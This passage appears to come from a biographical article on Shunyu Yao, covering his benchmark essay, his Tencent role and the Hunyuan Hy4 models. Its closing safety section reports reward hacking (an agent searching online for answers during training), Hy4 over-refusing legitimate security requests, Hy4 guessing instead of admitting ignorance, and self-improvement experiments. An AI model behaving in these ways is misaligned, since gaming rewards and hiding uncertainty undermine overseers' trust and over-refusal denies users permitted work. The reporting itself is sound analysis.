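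His own benchmarks show how easy this assumption is to miss. SWE-bench has about 190 problems per project on average, so an agent with a memory would have many chances to learn, but the standard test gives it none. τ-bench's reliability measure, pass^k, explicitly requires independent attempts.

Yao argues that in the second half, researchers should design tests around real-world usefulness, and solve them with the recipe or by adding something new to it. He says this requires thinking more like a product manager, and he expects the work to produce companies worth billions or trillions of dollars.

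Before Yao's essay, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) had already criticised the field's "fixation on benchmark scores", citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. It also pointed out that researchers often build benchmarks from whatever data is available, without first deciding which ability to measure. Yao's more original claim, which is also harder to establish, is that poor tests are the reason AI had changed the economy so little.

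### Slow adoption as a rival explanation

The economy may not have had time to absorb AI. Businesses have to reorganise work, train people and decide who is responsible for mistakes before they benefit from a new technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month as Yao's. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

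The timing supports this explanation, at least for agents. When Yao wrote, Operator was less than three months old and had launched only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Deep Research had reached subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan in late February. GDP figures available in April 2025 couldn't have shown much about the value of either, however good the tests were.

But weak tests can also slow adoption. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of people who use benchmarks in their work, found that a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it adopted. People working on products and policy wanted stricter evidence than researchers did, and one interviewee said that policy requires knowledge of "absolute capabilities", not just of which model is ahead. A company that can't tell from public scores whether an agent will do its work has to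 find out for itself, which takes time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) provided more direct evidence six months after the essay. It tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. Slow adoption therefore can't have been the main reason agents weren't taking over this kind of work in 2025. They could rarely do it to a professional standard, even though AI was already beating most people in exams, which is the gap Yao had described.

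This does not settle whether poor benchmarks were the cause. Even with perfect tests, researchers might have lacked a method that could pass them. The figure also covers only the agents of 2025 and only projects that can be handed over whole. Such projects are just one part of the economy, and are probably easier for agents than jobs that depend on colleagues and on knowing an organisation.

### Whether new methods still matter

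Yao still sees a need for new methods, although the essay can sound as if the time for inventing them is over, as when he asks what is left to do "if novel methods are no longer needed". He expects the recipe to crush incremental improvements, and he wants new tests because they would force researchers to invent methods that go beyond it.

One Hacker News commenter questioned whether the recipe worked as well as Yao said, because Claude could write a small program but got confused as the program grew. The commenter had once blamed this, as Yao does, on the inability to learn over time, but had come to think there were ways around it. A model could read all of a medium-sized project at once, and its developer could retrain it every few months. The commenter thought the remaining problem was that models missed crucial details in complicated material and then made things worse when they tried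 to correct their mistakes. If this was right about the models of early 2025, a benchmark with memory would not have been enough, and the models themselves had to improve. Another commenter found that AI assistants explained everyday application code better in practice than in evaluations, so the mismatch Yao described can also make models look worse than they are.

People who took up the essay's two examples mostly responded with new methods. Bojie Li, co-founder of the start-up Pine AI, built an October 2025 talk around them. In his slides, *Agent 的两朵乌云* ("The two dark clouds over agents"; Li, 2025), he treats them as faults in the agents more than in the tests. He complains that agents operate a screen three to five times more slowly than people, and that the ReAct loop makes them observe, think and act strictly in turn. He proposes letting agents do all three at once, so that they can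 keep listening while they think. For learning from experience, he suggests further training, putting past experience in the model's input, or storing it outside the model in a knowledge base or as new tools.

Yao also co-wrote *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a way for web agents to learn from earlier tasks without changing the model's parameters. He was the last of four authors, after Narasimhan. The paper starts from the same observation as the essay, that agents often fail on complex tasks in unfamiliar environments and aren't designed to learn from experience as they go.

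Progress on memory has been slower than on many other abilities. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) still describes AI systems as unable to keep learning over long periods, and suggests this may be partly because researchers lack a strong benchmark for it.

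## Chief AI scientist at Tencent, from 2025

In September 2025, the press reported Yao's move to Tencent. Asia Business Outlook repeated Chinese media reports that his pay package could exceed 100 million yuan, about $14 million. Tencent dismissed parts of the reporting as rumour but did not say which.

On 17 December Tencent announced that Yao was its chief AI scientist, reporting to Martin Lau. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he also became head of two departments, one for large language models and one for the AI infrastructure used to train and run them. In that role he reported to Lu Shan, president of Tencent's Technology Engineering Group. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) adds that Tencent set up two data departments in the same reorganisation, but does not name Yao as head of either.

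Sources disagree on when he started. The Information, as quoted by the newsletter Ben's Bites, reported that he joined in September. 郑栩彤 (2026) gives December in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai. September fits better with his leaving OpenAI that month, and December may just be the date of the public announcement.

### The January and June 2026 summits

Yao made his first public appearance in the new job on 10 January 2026, at the AGI-Next summit. Yu reports that he argued that AI for consumers and AI for businesses were diverging. He said most ChatGPT users did not need a highly intelligent model and had noticed little improvement in a year, but businesses usually got more work out of a more intelligent one. He therefore expected the gap between the best models for businesses and slightly weaker ones to widen. He described Tencent as mainly a consumer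 company, but its later models were aimed largely at office work and programming, where by his own argument even a small lag matters.

He also said that companies could create a lot of economic value just by deploying existing models, and that teaching people to use AI was one of the most meaningful things to do in China. He thought a Chinese company could join the global top tier within three to five years. He said the obstacles were computing power and chipmaking equipment, an immature market for business software, and a research culture that takes too few risks. He still considered OpenAI the most likely source of the next fundamental change in AI.

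On 5 June, Yao explained why he had joined Tencent in a conversation with Dowson Tong, the head of its cloud business, at a company conference. The transcript, 华尔街见闻's *汤道生 x 姚顺雨*, begins with the idea behind "The Second Half", that the hard part is now finding good problems. Yao said Tencent's products supply these problems, as well as the tools an agent needs, such as one for ordering a takeaway. He said they also supply context, meaning information about what a person or company is doing. Yao thought context would increasingly decide who wins, because models are getting better at turning complicated input into output.

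He ranked all this second, behind Tencent's culture. Its executives had struck him as honest about what they did badly, and he said the company relied on trust instead of metrics. He was speaking on stage with one of those executives, so this isn't very strong evidence. He wanted to build a lasting organisation in China for artificial general intelligence, with equal weight on basic model training, products and exploratory research, which he said China had too little of.

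Tong also asked whether Tencent had been slow in AI. Deng (2026) reports in *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* that Yao compared AI to personal computers in the 1970s and said he did not expect ChatGPT and Claude Code to be the only super apps. He did not deny that Tencent had taken detours, but he called them normal for a first attempt and said the important thing was to be honest about shortcomings and patient in correcting them.

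### Rebuilding Hunyuan

Hunyuan had been releasing models rapidly before Yao's appointment, with more than 30 in 2025 by Pandaily's count. In February 2026 the team rebuilt its pre-training and reinforcement learning systems. *Hy3 Preview*, an unsigned website about the first model from the rebuild, lists three principles behind it: develop well-rounded abilities, evaluate models honestly, and keep costs low relative to performance.

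郑栩彤 credits Yao with several changes. Hunyuan had trained on a lot of data of uneven quality, and before the release of Hy3 he cut much of the data that did not help. He also pushed for "co-design", in which the model team works with the people who build Tencent's products, starting with its chatbot Yuanbao. The team had cared a great deal about its rank on public leaderboards, and it now made user experience its goal.

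Yao said in June that there was no secret involved. He said a developer had to get the infrastructure and the data right, and that the algorithms were comparatively simple (quoted by 黄昱, 2026, in *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会*). He had made much the same claim about reinforcement learning in his essay.

Co-design affects both training and testing. *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (字母榜, 2026) describes how professional game developers at Tencent helped prepare training material and tests for game programming. For office work, Tencent built an internal test called WorkIndex from typical tasks in WorkBuddy, its office assistant, such as changing a few slides in an existing presentation or repairing a spreadsheet. The team first releases each large model as a "preview", puts it into products, and uses the resulting complaints to train the final version. By May, 131 of Tencent's internal products had connected to Hy3 preview.

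Yao's responsibilities grew again on 24 July, when Tencent merged Hunyuan's language and multimodal departments into one foundation model department under him, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan's Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026). The multimodal side had fallen behind. Unlike models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Kling AI, its latest video model, from November 2025, could not generate matching sound with the picture. Yonglong Tian, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI, had arrived earlier in July to develop models that understand images, and reported directly to Yao.

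### From Hy3 to Hy4

All five language models that Hunyuan released between April and November 2026 are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Almost every layer of Hy4 preview contains 256 specialised sub-networks, according to Tencent's Hugging Face page for the model, *Hy4-preview*. For each word fragment, the model picks eight of them and adds one that it always uses. The total number of parameters mainly determines how much memory a model takes up, and the number of active parameters determines most of the computing it does per fragment.

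| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | 23 April | 295 billion | 21 billion |
| Hy3 | early July | 295 billion | 21 billion |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion |
| Hy4 | 4 November (weights 20 November) | 770 billion | 49 billion |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November (weights 18 November) | about 220 billion | about 12 billion |

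The exact date for Hy3 preview comes from the unsigned website, though 郑栩彤 confirms the month. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the model download grew from 598 gigabytes to 1.56 terabytes in August. The maximum input also rose, from 256,000 word fragments to about a million. Hy4 preview still accepted only text. The final Hy4 can also process images and video, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026), and Tencent has now published the weights of all five models.

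Hy4 flash is the cheap version of Hy4, meant for everyday work. 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026) reports that 63.5 billion of the model's parameters are in a component called Engram. The team first trained the model to imitate the full Hy4's solutions, then used reinforcement learning to keep its reasoning short. By Tencent's figures, this halved the number of word fragments it needed to complete a task.

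### Tencent's tests and outside tests

Most of the published evidence that these models are useful at work comes from Tencent. The team reported that Hy3's common-sense errors had halved since the preview, in an evaluation based on real usage records. For Hy4 preview, it ran a blind comparison in which 163 of its own experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks on a scale up to 4. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, against 2.94 for the rival Chinese model Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM 5.3, also Chinese.

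Tencent's wording, "slightly ahead", is fair for the scores, but these leads are too small to show that Hy4 preview was the better model. The percentages on the model's page work out at 95 wins, 26 ties and 82 losses against GLM 5.3. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Against Kimi K3, the count was 104 wins to 83 losses, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

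A larger blind test of the final Hy4 covered finance, with 579 tasks taken from real work and 213 raters, 153 of them from outside institutions. 数智奔流's *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (2026) reports a score of 3.04 for Hy4, 2.97 for a DeepSeek model, and 2.68 for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The outside raters make this test more convincing than the engineering one, and the lead over two of the rivals is much bigger. But Tencent had trained Hy4 on more than ten thousand finance tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the model performs in fields where Tencent made no such effort.

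Tencent tested Hy4 flash separately by asking 85 employees who use WorkBuddy to rate the results of 259 tasks without knowing which model had done them. According to 字母榜, they gave Hy4 flash an average of 2.79 out of 4 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 an average of 2.81. Hy4 flash cost 0.26 yuan per task and took a median of 6.7 minutes. The test supports a claim of similar quality at a low price for the kind of work that Tencent's staff do. It is closer than an exam to what Yao asked for in "The Second Half", but the raters judged finished results, not the back-and-forth with a user that he considered so important. On WorkIndex, the full Hy4 scored 51.4, while flash scored 42.1 at about a twentieth of the cost.

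Outside evaluations are more mixed. According to 数智奔流, Hy4 scored 35 on the intelligence index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, second among Chinese developers but well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. It did better on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they carry out real tasks. 李 (2026), in *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报*, reports that it came 14th overall, less than 1% behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 62% cheaper per task. 李 also had Hy4 write an investment report on Tencent. It took almost two hours, with several error messages, and the report was very favourable to Tencent.

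Artificial Analysis also found that when Hy4 did not know an answer, it guessed in 89% of cases instead of admitting it. *腾讯混元Hy4* (刘 and 赵, 2026), a note for the brokerage Guosheng Securities, reports Tencent's internal result that errors caused by guessing had fallen from 23.1% to 5.6%. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the percentages measure different things. Tencent's result also came from a test of search, and Hy4 may well guess less when it can look things up.

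Hy4 is clearly behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. 东方财富网's *腾讯混元团队称Hy4跻身最强开源模型队列* (2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on some benchmarks but scored below both GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on most. The team acknowledged a large gap, and 刘 and 赵 mention programming and 3D modelling as weak points. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Tsinghua and Reddit, November 2026

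On 18 November Yao returned to Tsinghua and gave a closed talk to students of the Yao Class, in which he described his setback with LLaMA 13B. *海淀最值钱的"土特产"* (凤凰周刊, 2026) also mentions the visit.

Three days later, just after midnight in Beijing, he and his team spent two hours answering questions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. It was the team's first public session of this kind. Press reports attribute nearly all the answers to the team or to unnamed researchers, so they may not be Yao's own words.

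The team said the hardest behaviour to fix after pre-training was "overthinking". Hy4 often reasons for longer than a task requires, a flaw the team had already admitted in the preview. Users pointed out that the team had left out GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) and SWE-bench, which it considered saturated. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026), the team preferred to show results on harder benchmarks such as Agents' Last Exam. Hugging Face lists a GPQA Diamond score of 92.3 for Hy4 preview, which leaves little room for improvement and supports the team's view that the benchmark is saturated.

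In a second report on the session, *姚顺雨团队回应近百个问题*, 郑栩彤 (2026) writes that the team was also studying continual learning, in which a model keeps learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. This is close to the gap in memory that Yao had complained about in his essay. When asked, the team rated Hy4 at 2.5 on a scale where level 2 matches the median skilled adult and level 3 the top 10%.

### Whether chips limited Hy4's size

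One user said ByteDance and Kimi seemed to be heading for 3 or even 5 trillion parameters, and asked why Hunyuan had stopped at about 700 billion. The team answered that Hy3 and Hy4 had shown that smaller models could beat larger ones and cost less. It added that researchers learn more in the process.

This answer is plausible. Low cost was one of the principles of the February rebuild, and Tencent has to run its models for a very large number of users. Hy4 was also already 2.6 times the size of Hy3. In 每日经济新闻's *"像赌一把全押"* (2026), a team member recalls that they had run fewer experiments than they wanted to find out which ingredients mattered, and that starting the training felt like betting everything on one hand. The team might reasonably have avoided a bigger jump even with plenty of chips.

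But the team also said that it believes in scaling and that the next generation will be significantly larger, which suggests it didn't think 770 billion was the right size. When a user asked whether Hunyuan could catch up despite restrictions on advanced chips, the team said it was getting the most out of the resources it had. In January, Yao had called computing power a bottleneck for Chinese AI.

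The team probably chose Hy4's size within the limits of its chip supply. With more chips it could have run the missing experiments and trained a larger model sooner, but nothing it said shows that it wanted a larger Hy4 and had to give it up. Parameter counts are also weak evidence of a chip shortage, because a developer can add parameters to a mixture-of-experts model without making more of them active. The amount of computing used to train Hy4 would be better evidence.

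### AI safety and self-improving AI

Yao's clearest statement on the risks of agents dates from his doctorate. In a short ethics statement, the ReAct paper warns that a language model connected to the web or the physical world could look up private information or take harmful actions. The researchers limited the danger by letting the model use only Wikipedia, which it could not edit, and the simulated shop, where it could not make real purchases. In their accounts of his January and June 2026 appearances, Yu, Deng and 黄昱 report nothing from him about AI safety or self-improving AI. Hunyuan's disclosures on these subjects come from Tencent and the team.

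Tencent published a safety report, or system card, with Hy4's weights on 20 November, covering the methods and results of the safety evaluation and the known risks. 每日经济新闻's *腾讯混元发布Hy4大模型* (2026) had reported at the launch that the company would pay particular attention to cyberattacks and biological risks.

On Reddit the next day, a user who had read the report asked whether Hy4 would refuse legitimate requests from security engineers, who use much the same techniques as attackers to analyse malware and investigate break-ins. The team said its evaluation had found Hy4 strong at discovering vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them, and admitted that the model still refused too many legitimate requests. 钛媒体's *姚顺雨现身Reddit答问两小时*, which the publisher labels as AI-generated, adds that the team had removed training data mainly about exploits and attacks, trained the model to refuse, and had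 testers try to get around the safeguards.

Removing the data matters more for a model with open weights than for a closed one. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo the model's refusals with a fairly small amount of further training, while teaching it something it never learned takes more work. Tencent also can't withdraw the weights once people have copied them. When a user asked whether Tencent would still publish its weights if it had the most powerful AI in the world, the team confirmed only that it would stay with open weights at the present stage.

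The team gave an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut. If an agent has access to the internet during training, it may search for the answer instead of solving the problem. This is as much a measurement problem as a safety problem, because the researchers cannot tell whether training has improved the agent's ability until they block such searches.

Tencent made bolder claims about self-improvement in its August publicity than its researchers did in November. It announced that Hy4 preview had helped develop itself by proposing training methods, running experiments and using the results in the next round, and called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". It said the model had also raised the throughput of the system that runs it by 31.8%.

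In the Reddit session, the team described another experiment, in which Hy4 used a research framework called Hyra 2.0 to improve the system for pre-training a small model. Hy4 then trained a model that did better on several evaluations. But the team said that most of the gain came from processing more data in the same time, and that Hy4 was still poor at judging which training ideas were worth trying. People therefore still had to choose the direction of the research. The team said recursive self-improvement was at an early stage, but it has built internal benchmarks for the abilities it requires and is developing Hyra 3.0.
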